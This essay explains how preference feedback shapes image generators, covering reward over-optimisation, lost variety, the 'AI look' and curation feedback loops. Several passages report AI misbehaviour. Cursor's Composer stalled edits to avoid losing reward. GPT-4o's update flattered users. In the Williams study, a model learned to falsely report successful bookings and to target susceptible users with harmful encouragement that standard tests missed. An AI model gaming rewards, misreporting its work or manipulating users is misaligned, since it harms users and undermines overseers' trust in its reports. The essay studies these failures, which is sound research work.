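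Botto, which the artist Mario Klingemann and others launched in 2021, is the closest of the three to today's commercial generators. It uses existing image models to make many pictures, and its community votes on a selection of them every week. The project auctions the winning picture. The votes also train a "taste model", a selector that helps choose the pictures for later rounds, and they influence the prompts. The community's taste can therefore shape Botto's output without any change to the generator's weights.

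### Why image generators wait longer

Developers of fast systems have given several reasons why they update quickly or why doing so is difficult. They were writing about recommenders and code, so applying their reasons to image generators is an inference.

The most basic difference is how quickly the patterns being learned change. In their account of Monolith, Liu and colleagues write that a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next, whereas "visual and linguistic patterns barely develop in a time scale of centuries". The second claim is an exaggeration, since fashions in images change within months and new products and faces appear all the time, but a generator that gets a new version every few months can follow most of those changes. Fresh feedback is probably also less valuable for image generators because users begin by describing what they want, while Taobao has to predict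 what a shopper wants before she types anything.

Cursor says it trains Composer in large batches because feedback is noisy. It can at least check later whether an edit is still in the user's code, which is better evidence of quality than a click. The problem is probably harder for image generators, because they make new pictures for each request and often only one person sees them, while thousands of people may react to the same video in a recommender. A reward model can combine reactions to similar pictures, but it introduces errors of its own.

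The cost of training is an inferred reason, and it is weaker than it seems. Copying the weights takes little time. A generator with 20 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 40 gigabytes, which the network described above could transfer in about three seconds. Computing the new weights takes much longer, but the short tuning runs at JD.com and Cursor suggest that a large company could afford to tune an image model every day, at least by training a small adapter.

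Testing is harder to speed up. Cursor says it tests each new version of Composer because an update can make the model worse in unexpected ways. Even so, Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Staff monitoring the model noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. A program can often run code to see whether it works, but judging whether a picture is attractive or misleading takes either people or another fallible model. This may be why image developers release new versions less often, though that is an inference. JD.com's human reviews of adverts are consistent with it.

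Users of image generators may also want the model to stay the same. A programmer can accept a suggestion from a model that changed an hour ago if the code works, but someone illustrating a children's book needs the same fox on every page. If the weights changed every five hours, the prompt and seed she saved in the morning might produce a different fox by evening.

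## What goes wrong when a generator is trained once on a batch of preferences?

A single round of training on preference data can introduce flaws that the reward model misses, narrow the range of pictures the generator makes, and favour whatever people like at first glance. All of this can happen before any user sees the new version, and with careful ratings as well as with clicks. A company that updates its generator twice a year has months to test each version, but the slow schedule doesn't make the training itself safe.

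### Over-optimisation step by step

A reward model learns from a limited number of choices. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that it is accurate only for images like those in its training data. Tuning makes the generator produce more of whatever scores highly. At first the new images resemble the ones people judged, and they may improve. As training continues, the resemblance weakens and the scores become less reliable.

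Training favours the images that the reward model overrates, so the scoring errors don't cancel out. If a generator makes 100 equally good pictures and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of half a point, the top-scoring picture will be overrated by about 1.25 points on average. If extra contrast caused the error, training will add contrast to more pictures whether or not it improves them. Researchers usually call this reward hacking.

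The standard safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(tuned generator ‖ starting generator)

The KL divergence measures how far the generator has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the pictures the tuned generator makes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each picture has become. The number β sets the penalty for moving. A large β keeps the generator close to the starting model, while a small one allows big changes for small gains in score.

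He and colleagues give the formula for a generator that strikes this balance perfectly:

p(image) ∝ p₀(image) × e^(reward / β)

Here p₀ is the probability of the image under the starting model. If the starting model makes two images equally often and their rewards differ by d, the tuned model makes the higher-scoring image e^(d/β) times as often as the other.

| β | How often the generator makes an image with a one-point lead, relative to the other |
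|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times |
| 0.1 | About 22,000 times |

In the Bradley-Terry model, people choose an image over one that scores a point lower 73% of the time. With β at 1, the generator produces the two images in the same 73:27 ratio. With β at 0.1, it almost never produces the lower-scoring image, even though people chose that image 27% of the time. A generator can therefore lose variety even when its reward model is perfectly accurate. The formula describes an ideal end point, and a real training run may stop well short of it.

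Training amplifies the reward model's mistakes in the same way. If one picture in 1,000 has a flaw that leads the reward model to overrate it by two points, the flawed pictures will outnumber the others by 22 to 1 at a β of 0.2.

The KL penalty does little to protect variety. Suppose a generator stops producing nine tenths of its outputs and keeps making the remaining tenth in the same relative proportions. The KL divergence is then ln 10, or about 2.3, so the penalty is only 0.23 points when β is 0.1. The narrowing still improves the training objective if the remaining tenth scores, on average, more than 0.23 points above the old average.

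Choosing a better β may not solve the problem. He and colleagues trained a tiny diffusion model to produce clusters of points instead of images, and gave several of the clusters high rewards. With a large β, the rewards did not rise, and with a small one, the variety of the model's output collapsed. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in image models the penalty mainly changes how long the damage takes. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar rewards, their pictures had similar faults.

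He and colleagues propose penalising only about 10% of the images in each batch, those that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. A large disagreement suggests that the score is wrong. This works only if the other models don't make the same mistake.

### What over-optimised pictures look like

Reward models share some mistakes. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, put together 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had judged to contain visible faults. They checked which image each reward model scored higher.

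| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Score (HPS) | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS, trained on people's choices between images, did about as well as chance, and Aesthetic Score favoured the flawed image more often than not. The method of He and colleagues relies on two checks, an aesthetic score and ImageReward, so it would probably miss some malformed objects. To detect such faults, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward by automatically refining the instructions they gave to a general vision-language model.

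They also trained Janus-Pro, an open image model, on several rewards separately. With HPS as the reward, it made oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well, and its scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. With an object detector as the reward, it made simpler scenes with the object in the middle, and its aesthetic scores fell. Every reward, including a combination of HPS and the detector, led to structural faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

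The untuned model scored 0.36 for realism and 0.38 for aesthetics on WISE, a test for image generators. Tuning it with HPS raised those scores to 0.45 and 0.61. Adding ArtifactReward then raised realism to 0.58 but lowered aesthetics to 0.55. An over-optimised model can still beat its predecessor on average, which may be why companies release such models.

Automatically checkable rewards can cause problems too. *Flow-GRPO* used GenEval, a test of counts, colours and positions. *Explicit Critic Guidance* reports that when GenEval is the only reward, the generator often simplifies the composition and leaves out the background, neither of which GenEval measures.

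### Higher scores, less variety

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on preferences affects the variety of a generator's images. It started with ReFL, an existing method that uses the reward model more directly than ordinary reinforcement learning does. Because the reward model is a neural network, the training program can calculate which small changes to a picture would raise its score, then adjust the generator's weights to make those changes.

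As Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained to score well on HPS, the faces it generated became more alike and similar spots of light appeared in the backgrounds. The training took about nine hours on a single graphics processor, or 40 hours for the larger SDXL.

A picture's layout, background and poses take shape in the early denoising steps, so their first remedy was to run the original model for those steps and the tuned model for the rest. This kept more of the original variety. But a ReFL-tuned model needs many steps to improve a picture, so switching to it late gave worse results.

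ImageReFL therefore trains the model to make its improvements in the last few steps. The training program adds noise to a real photograph, has the model turn it back into a clean picture, and adjusts the weights to raise the picture's score. To limit overfitting, it also continues some ordinary training on photographs and uses the original ReFL method at every fourth step.

| SDXL tuned to score well on HPS | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward | Variety |
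|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL for all 40 steps | 39.31 | 22.96 | 1.475 | 0.153 |
| Original model for 20 steps, then ReFL | 37.02 | 23.25 | 1.445 | 0.232 |
| Original model for 35 steps, then ImageReFL | 37.00 | 23.54 | 1.519 | 0.212 |

ReFL got the highest HPS, the score it was trained on, but ImageReFL did better on the other two reward models and had 38% more variety. Variety is the average difference between images made from the same prompt, as measured by a separate neural network.

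People also preferred the pictures with the lower HPS. In a study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, ImageReFL's SDXL pictures beat ReFL's in 72.3% of comparisons for attractiveness and 68.5% for variety. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on HPS, though, ImageReFL won only 45.9% for attractiveness. Sorokin and colleagues' results table has no row for the untuned models, so it doesn't show how much of the original variety ImageReFL preserves. The method also requires keeping two sets of weights, which is a burden with large models.

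Researchers disagree about why the narrowing happens. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes it to the common practice of scoring only the finished picture and crediting every denoising step equally, which encourages shortcuts such as repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns. *TMPO* (2026) attributes it to maximising reward, and proposes training the generator to match a whole distribution of rewarded images instead. It also notes that variety matters more for images than for many language tasks, because a prompt can have many good pictures, while a question may have only one answer.

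*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* instead points to biases in the reward model and gives uniform styles and overexposure as typical results. *PAST* (2026) still describes the problem as unresolved.

### Similar trouble without a reward model

DPO can also make a generator less likely to produce the images people preferred, because it can widen the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected images while lowering both. If the preferred image's log-probability drops by 1 and the rejected image's drops by 3, the gap grows by 2. The lost probability goes to other images, including ones nobody has judged.

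In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe training Krea 2, an image generator released in 2026. With several mixtures of preference data, the model drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining, and fine-grained artefacts appeared late in the process. The researchers changed the DPO formula to reduce the drift.

Krea 2's later reinforcement learning ran into the problem Hong and colleagues describe. Optimising only for aesthetics and prompt-following could produce extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text. People spot these errors easily, but general-purpose AI judges often miss them. Lee and colleagues trained a separate reward model to detect them.

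Krea also trains a prompt model that expands short requests into detailed descriptions. Lee and colleagues found that such models can settle on one safe "house style" that earns high rewards. They added a reward for visual variety within each group of pictures, and variety quickly collapsed when they tried to phase that reward out. A company that trains only its prompt model, as JD.com does for its adverts, could lose variety without changing the image generator's weights. The report gives no figures for these effects, but a developer has little reason to invent faults in its own training.

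### Why quick choices reward immediate appeal

Someone who compares two pictures for a few seconds sees bright colours and a smiling face at once, but may miss a sixth finger. Suppose a glossy picture has a flaw that 20% of raters notice, and all of them pick the other image. If 75% of the remaining raters pick the glossy one, it wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these votes gives it a lead of

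ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4 points

At a β of 0.1, the ideal tuned generator would make the glossy picture about 58 times as often as its rival if it made them equally often before tuning. If half the raters had noticed the flaw, the glossy picture would have won only 37.5% of the comparisons, and training would have made it rarer. The bias in this example comes from how briefly people look at the pictures, not from an attempt by the company to maximise engagement.

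Pairwise choices also don't show whether a generator's images are repetitive. A rater can reasonably prefer the sunset in pair after pair without realising that these votes will train the generator to put sunsets in everyone's landscapes. The reward doesn't measure repetition either, because it averages scores for individual images. Only the KL penalty discourages the generator from answering every request for a dog with the same high-scoring picture.

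Gwern gives a similar explanation in *Generative AI mode collapse* for why developers accept the loss of variety. Preference tuning makes the default output look better immediately, but the loss of variety is visible only across a large collection of images. Sorokin and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people rows of images and asking which row was more diverse. A company could collect votes on sets in the same way, but those votes would affect the model only if the training reward included variety.

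### Where the "AI look" comes from

People often recognise AI-made images by their shiny surfaces, bright lighting, waxy skin and blurred backgrounds. Gwern attributes the "Midjourney look" to preference tuning. Others think the pretraining images, the way the models work or the prompts matter more.

Krea's own explanation involves both preferences and training data. In 2025 it worked with Black Forest Labs (BFL) on FLUX.1 Krea, which BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents as overcoming the "oversaturated 'AI look'". *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's argument that large, mixed collections of preferences help with goals that have a right answer, such as anatomy and legible text, but harm aesthetics. If one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model tuned on both users' choices satisfies neither.

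Averaging raters' scores can favour a style that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half the raters give fashion photographs 10 out of 10 and minimalist drawings 2, and the other half do the opposite. Both styles average 6, so a glossy compromise that everyone gives 7 has the highest average. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's work, lists simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a narrower range of colour among the results of mixing tastes.

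Krea's solution still uses preferences, but from people who share a clear artistic direction. Krea therefore attributes the problem more to the choice of raters than to preference tuning itself.

Krea also criticises LAION Aesthetics, a model that developers use to select attractive training images. Krea found that the model favours pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Those biases closely match the AI look and can enter a generator during pretraining, before any preference tuning.

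But according to Disley (2024), in *Midjourney Distilled*, the developers of LAION Aesthetics trained it on people's scores out of ten for how much they liked the look of an image. Raters and training data are therefore partly overlapping causes, since ratings can shape a model through the images it learns from, through later tuning, or both. Disley also says that Midjourney uses its pair rankings for reinforcement learning, which is more than the company revealed in its V7 and V8 announcements.

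In *Why Does AI Art Look Like That?*, Goree adds a technical cause. He argues that diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, also remove small irregularities in texture. Measurements show much less fine detail in Midjourney's images than in real photographs, while an older type of generator that doesn't use denoising produced very noisy images. Goree also sees the influence of beginners' photography rules in Midjourney's compositions. He thinks that controlling generators with text prompts limits how images can look, but he doesn't consider the look inevitable.

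Prompts may also contribute, since the model fills in whatever they leave open. *The rise of opinionated models* reports a small test of detailed prompts, in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, described three photographs, and an OpenAI model and FLUX.1 Krea generated pictures from the descriptions. It describes OpenAI's pictures as shinier and Krea's as more like snapshots. The description of one portrait asked for a soft background blur and a warm atmosphere, so the prompt requested some of the AI look. But both models received the same descriptions, so the prompts can't explain the difference between them. Three pictures and one person's judgement are weak evidence, and the two models differ in far more than their preference data.

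To separate the causes, researchers would have to change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Test that would isolate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | Use the same prompts and seeds before and after tuning one model | Faces became more alike as Sorokin and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Choice of reward or raters | Tune copies of one model on different rewards or different people's choices | HPS gave Hong and colleagues saturated pictures, while an object detector gave plain ones; two HERO evaluators taught separate models to prefer green or snowy mountains |
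| Pretraining images | Train the same design with and without an aesthetic filter, and skip preference tuning | Krea 2 had problems with saturation and texture before its preference tuning |
| Denoising | Compare untuned diffusion models with other untuned generators trained on the same pictures | Goree's comparison includes Midjourney, whose full training process isn't public |
| Prompts | Give one model vague and detailed versions of the same request | The three-photograph test used only detailed prompts |

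The Krea 2 result is the clearest evidence against blaming preference tuning alone. Lee and colleagues report that high saturation and poor textures were common in early versions of the model, and that training on a small set of hand-picked images helped fix them before preference tuning began. They also kept AI-generated pictures out of the pretraining data, because even a small share biased what the model produced. If other developers are less strict, one company's tuned look can end up in another company's training data.

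Experiments by Hong and colleagues and by Sorokin and colleagues show that training on preferences can by itself create saturation and sameness. How much each cause contributes in Midjourney's and OpenAI's generators is unknown. Outsiders can't run the before-and-after test without access to the models as they were before preference tuning.

### When ChatGPT became a flatterer

One of the best-documented failures of training on user feedback comes from text generation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that caused GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

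OpenAI initially thought that several changes, which had each looked helpful, may together have caused the problem. The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought users' ratings had probably contributed, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the flattery worse.

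The update was one of OpenAI's routine releases. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new training followed by tests. It rolled this one out on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

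The tests before release had mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had used in training. Checking the model this way was like judging ReFL by its HPS. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

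An image company could make the same mistake. If it tunes a generator on quick votes and then asks users to vote on whether the new version is better, voters may favor the same superficial polish both times. Alibaba avoided a similar problem with the Qwen App by also counting how many images users kept.

The harm applies less to image generators. ChatGPT was responding to what people told it about their lives, so its agreement could reinforce a bad decision. A picture of a mountain doesn't have that effect. The nearest equivalent might be a photo editor that makes people slimmer or smooths their skin when they only asked for a new background, but that is an analogy, not a reported result of preference tuning.

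Loss of variety might also go unnoticed for longer than flattery did, because it shows up only across many pictures, while a single conversation can reveal a flattering chatbot. OpenAI could withdraw its update within days because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers. A developer that publishes a generator's weights can release a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

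## What happens when users' choices are fed back round after round?

In a curation loop, a company repeatedly retrains a model on the outputs of its own that users picked. Each retrained model makes the next images users choose from, so a style that gains a little in one round starts the next with a larger share. This buildup is a problem that doesn't arise in a single round. The published theory of such loops describes batched retraining, because the weights change only between rounds, not while users are choosing.

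### From picks to the next version

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a simple version of the loop. In each round the generator makes K images, a user picks one, and the company trains the next version to imitate the picks. The training uses no reward model and ignores the images that nobody picked. Users' tastes enter the mathematics as a hidden score r for each image, and

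P(a user picks image i) = e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + … + e^r(K))

With two images, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the new version reproduces the picks perfectly, then

new share of an image = old share × K × P(a user picks it from a set of K)

This probability is an average over the other images that might appear in the set. An image keeps its share if users pick it exactly as often as chance would predict, and becomes more common if they pick it more often. No image can become more than K times as common in one round, so smaller sets slow the loop down.

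Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest value of e^r)

The average score therefore keeps rising as long as some images score higher than others. It approaches the highest score among the images the first version could make, and the variance in scores shrinks to zero. Variety survives only among images that tie for the top score, which keep their original proportions relative to one another. If people liked all sunsets equally and preferred them to everything else, the loop would end with a full range of sunsets and no other pictures.

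The proof also shows that repeated mild rounds can narrow the output as much as over-optimisation within one round. When K is very large, t rounds of picking have the same effect as a single run of reward-based tuning with a penalty β of 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1, at which a one-point lead in reward eliminates almost every rival image.

### Two styles, counted in rounds

Suppose a generator makes pictures in styles A and B, half of each, and users who see one of each pick A 60% of the time. They choose between pairs. If A's share is p, both pictures are in style A in p² of the pairs, and the pair is mixed in 2p(1 − p) of them. A's share among the picks is then

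p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2 × p(1 − p)

Style A gains most when the styles are equally common, because that is when mixed pairs are most frequent. Later gains are smaller, but nothing in the formula reverses them.

| A's share of the output | Pairs | Sets of four | Very large sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 55% | 58% | 60% |
| After 5 rounds | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| After 10 rounds | 89% | 96% | 98% |
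| First round above 95% | 14th | 10th | 8th |

Even if users choose style A over style B only six times in ten, repeated rounds remove nearly all of style B. When users choose between pairs, style A's share never rises by more than five percentage points per round, so a tester who compared only consecutive versions could easily miss the trend.

Reference data changes the outcome. This is data from outside the loop, such as real photographs, that the company mixes into every round of training. Ferbach and colleagues also allow it to be a stock of images from the first version of the model. If reference data makes up a fraction a of each round's training set, then

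new share = a × (share in the reference data) + (1 − a) × (share among the picks)

Suppose the reference data contains equal amounts of A and B, and users again choose between pairs.

| Reference data in each round | Where A's share settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% |

When half of each round's data comes from outside, A settles near 55% of the output and stays there. Even when only a tenth comes from outside, B still makes up about a fifth of the output. Users' preference still has an effect, but the outside data pulls the model back towards the same fixed mixture each round.

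Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far the output can move from the reference data. It applies when users pick one image from each set of K and the picks make up less than 1/K of each training set, which means less than half for pairs and less than a quarter for sets of four. For example, if users choose between pairs and their picks supply a third of the data, no image can ever become more than twice as common as it is in the reference data. The example with half reference data narrowly fails the condition but is still stable, so a loop that fails it won't necessarily collapse.

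### Tests on small pictures

To test the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images, and the researchers retrained it on 2,500 of them, picked using an image classifier in place of users.

In the first test, an image's score rose with the classifier's confidence that it showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to airplanes. This confirms the mathematics but isn't surprising, since the score favored airplanes.

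The second test is more relevant to a company that only wants better pictures. Here an image scored well if the classifier was confident about its class, whatever the class. Nothing in the score favoured cats over ships, yet the classes became increasingly unequal because the classifier recognises some more easily than others. A rating system that rewards clear pictures could squeeze out subjects that are hard to depict clearly, even if nobody dislikes them.

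In the third test, the researchers kept the confidence score but took two thirds of each training set from real photographs. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score rose for a while before levelling off.

Precision, which measures how many generated images resemble real ones, went up in all three tests. Someone judging the pictures one at a time might therefore have thought the model was improving, even as it lost most of its subjects.

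### Users who want the model to fail

In Ferbach and colleagues' model, every pick reflects what users like. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, ask what happens if a rival company pays people to pick badly. The rival studies its own customers to learn what the public likes, then tells its recruits which choices would do the most damage.

In the two-style example, a minority of users can reverse the outcome. Suppose a fifth of users are recruits who always pick B, and the rest pick A 60% of the time. A then wins 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the mixed pairs, so without reference data B will eventually take over, although most users prefer A. If the same fifth clicked at random instead, A would win 58% of the mixed pairs, and the loop would still move toward A, only more slowly.

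Wei and Zhang prove a general version of this. Honest users' satisfaction keeps rising despite the attack if their scores have positive covariance with the attackers' scores, meaning that images that please one group tend to please the other. The guarantee fails when the two groups' scores are opposed.

One experiment tested an attack on this feedback using CIFAR-10 and simulated users who ranked the ten classes from airplanes at the top to trucks at the bottom. The attack reversed the recorded choice in 20% of the image pairs. When the reversals were random, the model still generated a reasonable number of airplanes and cars. When an algorithm chose which pairs to reverse, the output shifted to the classes at the bottom of the ranking.

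On a scale from 1 for a truck to 10 for an airplane, an even mix of classes would average 5.5. After one round, honest picks had raised the average to 6.36. The five kinds of attack cancelled nearly all of that gain, holding the average between 5.47 and 5.65.

Adding real photographs moved the classes back towards their proportions in the photographs, but not towards what users wanted. In the two-style example with a fifth of users attacking, training on half reference data would stop B from taking over, but would leave A at 49%, below the 55% it would have had without the attack. Limited reference data thus protects variety better than it protects users' influence over the model.

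A company could also discard suspicious votes, but Wei and Zhang warn that this might remove the honest choices of people with unusual tastes. They assume the attacker knows a lot about the target, including how many of the reversed choices end up in its training data. They don't report any such attack on a real service.

### When the model changes what people like

People who see thousands of glossy pictures may come to expect gloss. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this possibility to the loop. Their model describes the public's taste as a list of numbers, one for each feature of a picture, and updates it after every round:

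new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the new model's images

This β sets how quickly people's tastes shift toward the model's output, from 0, where tastes never change, to 1, where people want whatever they have just been shown. It is unrelated to the penalty in preference tuning.

If the company trains only on users' picks, the loop can end with the model making only one kind of image and the public wanting only that kind. Any kind of image can win in this way, because the model's output and the public's taste then sustain each other. Wei and colleagues call the route to such an end "winner lock-in". Once one kind of image dominates the output and the public's taste is close to it, people pick it more often, the next version makes more of it, and tastes move closer still. If tastes are fixed, the winner is whatever people liked best at the start, but if tastes drift,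 it can also depend on what the first version happened to make.

The proof of lock-in applies only if, at the start, one kind of image already makes up most of the output and tastes already lean strongly towards it. It doesn't show that a slight early lead will always grow until nothing else is left.

With enough reference data, the loop instead has a single stable outcome, which it reaches from any starting point. Wei and colleagues prove this when

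η × (L₁ + 2L₂) < 1

where η is the share of users' picks in the training data. L₁ limits how much a change in the model's output can affect the next round, and L₂ does the same for a change in taste. When the condition holds, two loops that start from different models and different tastes get closer together in every round, so they must end in the same place.

Both limits grow very quickly with τ, which measures how strictly people's choices follow their tastes:

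L₁ = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L₂ = 2τ × e^(4τ)

If people choose almost at random, their picks can make up at most about a sixth of the data. At the τ of 5 used in the experiments, that limit falls to about one picture in ten billion. The formula assumes the worst case, and Wei and colleagues call its range conservative. It shows that enough reference data will work, but it can't be used to decide how much a company needs.

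Their main experiments had more encouraging results for the amount. These again used CIFAR-10, with 20 rounds of 10,000 images each and simulated users who at first liked only one class.

| Users' initial taste | Reference data | Result by round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | None | Over 95% airplanes |
| Cats | None | Mostly cats |
| Airplanes | 50% | About half airplanes |
| Airplanes or cats | 90% | All ten classes close to equal, whichever users liked |

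The stable result with 90% reference data lies far outside the proven range.

The content of the reference data mattered as well as the amount. The researchers wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output, even though users wanted airplanes. When reference data with an even mix of classes made up half the training data, all four fell short, at between 5.9% and 7.7%. When the reference data consisted almost entirely of those four classes, all four stayed above 8%, even though it made up only a third of the training data. A company could protect rare styles in the same way, but its staff would first have to decide which ones to protect.

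We can learn little about drifting tastes from these experiments, because β was only 0.01 and tastes barely moved. Airplanes took over mainly because the simulated users wanted them from the start, much as in Ferbach and colleagues' first test. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3, the takeover slowed. The model's first versions still made all ten classes, so these faster-adapting users became less focused on airplanes. Their preference for airplanes strengthened again only once airplanes had become common.

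The evidence that people's tastes follow AI output is also indirect. Wei and colleagues cite studies in which AI writing assistants changed people's style and opinions. The closest evidence for images comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who found that Midjourney users adapted their prompts to the model, but this doesn't show that users came to like different pictures.

### Repeated batches that teach manipulation

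The models above lose variety or drift away from what users want. Language models trained repeatedly on users' approval can also learn behaviour that harms the people who approve of it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, a language model talked to users, who gave some conversations a thumbs up or down. The model learned in a batch after these conversations, when training made the approved kinds of answer more likely and the disapproved kinds less likely. The updated model then began the next round.

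The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and gave mostly acceptable answers, but within a few rounds it learned to give harmful ones. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done and rated the model lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to report a successful booking. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them, so it learned to do that.

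Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users susceptible in this way, while the others rewarded sound advice. The model learned to distinguish the two groups using descriptions of their character. It gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and proper advice to everyone else, even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. The model's average behaviour looked good, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language often didn't detect a problem.

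Mixing in other data gave much less protection than in the image experiments. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. This may be because reference photographs show the generator the full range of pictures it should keep making, while general safety examples may not cover the particular conversations in which users reward a harmful answer. The model can then learn from both the safety examples and the users' rewards without conflict.

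The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the false reports of success, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Batching let the researchers inspect the data and test each version, but it didn't remove the incentive. The researchers designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour in certain situations, so the results don't show how often real people would reward it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small susceptible minority is realistic, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that real ratings can at least encourage flattery.

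An image generator usually has too little information about its users for this kind of targeting, but a personal profile could supply it. If a company trained shared weights on clicks while giving the generator each person's profile, the generator could learn to produce different pictures for people who respond to, say, flattering portraits. None of the experiments described here tested that.

### How closely companies follow the loop

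In the theory, every image users pick comes from the current model and is added to the next model's training set. Midjourney's rating parties differ because many of the images weren't typical of its current model. Votes on such images can train a reward model to predict users' taste without passing the latest version's tendencies on to the next. The ratings of V8.1 images that Midjourney collected to improve V8.2 come closer to the theory, but the company hasn't said whether it trained on the winning images themselves.

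Restarting from a base model can stop the effect from building up. In the example of styles A and B, if the company learns a reward model from users' votes and tunes the same base model for every release, with a penalty β of 1, A's share will be 60% in every release, because each run begins from an even mix. If the company instead starts each run from the last release and lets the model move equally far again, A's share will pass 95% in the eighth release. Alibaba restarted from a base model at least once, when it retrained the model that suggests edits in the Qwen App.

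A restart doesn't help if the company trains directly on the images users picked, because those images carry the old version's mixture of styles into the new one.

Most developers also train on far more than their users' picks. For example, Krea 2's pretraining data and hand-picked images should both act like reference data. Filtering can counteract this effect, because an aesthetic filter selects for the same taste in every round, and Ferbach and colleagues' second test shows that even an apparently neutral score can favour some subjects. Without knowing the proportions, outsiders can't tell whether a commercial model has enough outside data to stay stable.

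The theory also treats the public as one person with somewhat unpredictable taste. Real users disagree, and the number of images they see then matters in a new way. Suppose 60% of users always pick A when they can and 40% always pick B. With pairs, the shares change exactly as before, and B disappears. With sets of four, B settles at about 32% of the output. Even when B is rare, a user who wants it has four chances to find one. As B becomes very rare, each round multiplies its share by

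4 × 0.4 = 1.6

so it recovers. A style that only 20% of users want would have a multiplier of 0.8 and would die out. In general, sets of K images preserve a rare style only if more than one user in K always picks it. Wei and colleagues sketch a version of their model with several groups of users but leave its behaviour as an open question.

Prompts also protect minority styles, an effect the basic theory leaves out. Someone who types "watercolour" will see mostly watercolours and pick one, so the style stays in the training data. The feedback loop would mainly affect details the prompt doesn't specify, such as the lighting or the kind of face.

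Real training also moves more slowly than the mathematics suggests. In Wei and colleagues' airplane experiment, a model that copied the picks perfectly would have reached about 94% airplanes after one round, but the trained model took many rounds to get that far. A second type of image generator had reached only about 59% by the tenth round, and its pictures had become blurry. The theory doesn't account for blurring because it assumes perfect learning. The two-style example therefore shows the general shape of the process but is a poor forecast of how many rounds any particular model would take.

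All the image experiments used tiny pictures, with classifiers in place of people. They show that the loop can narrow a real neural network's output and that outside data can prevent this. They can't establish how strong the effect would be in a large commercial generator with millions of different prompts.

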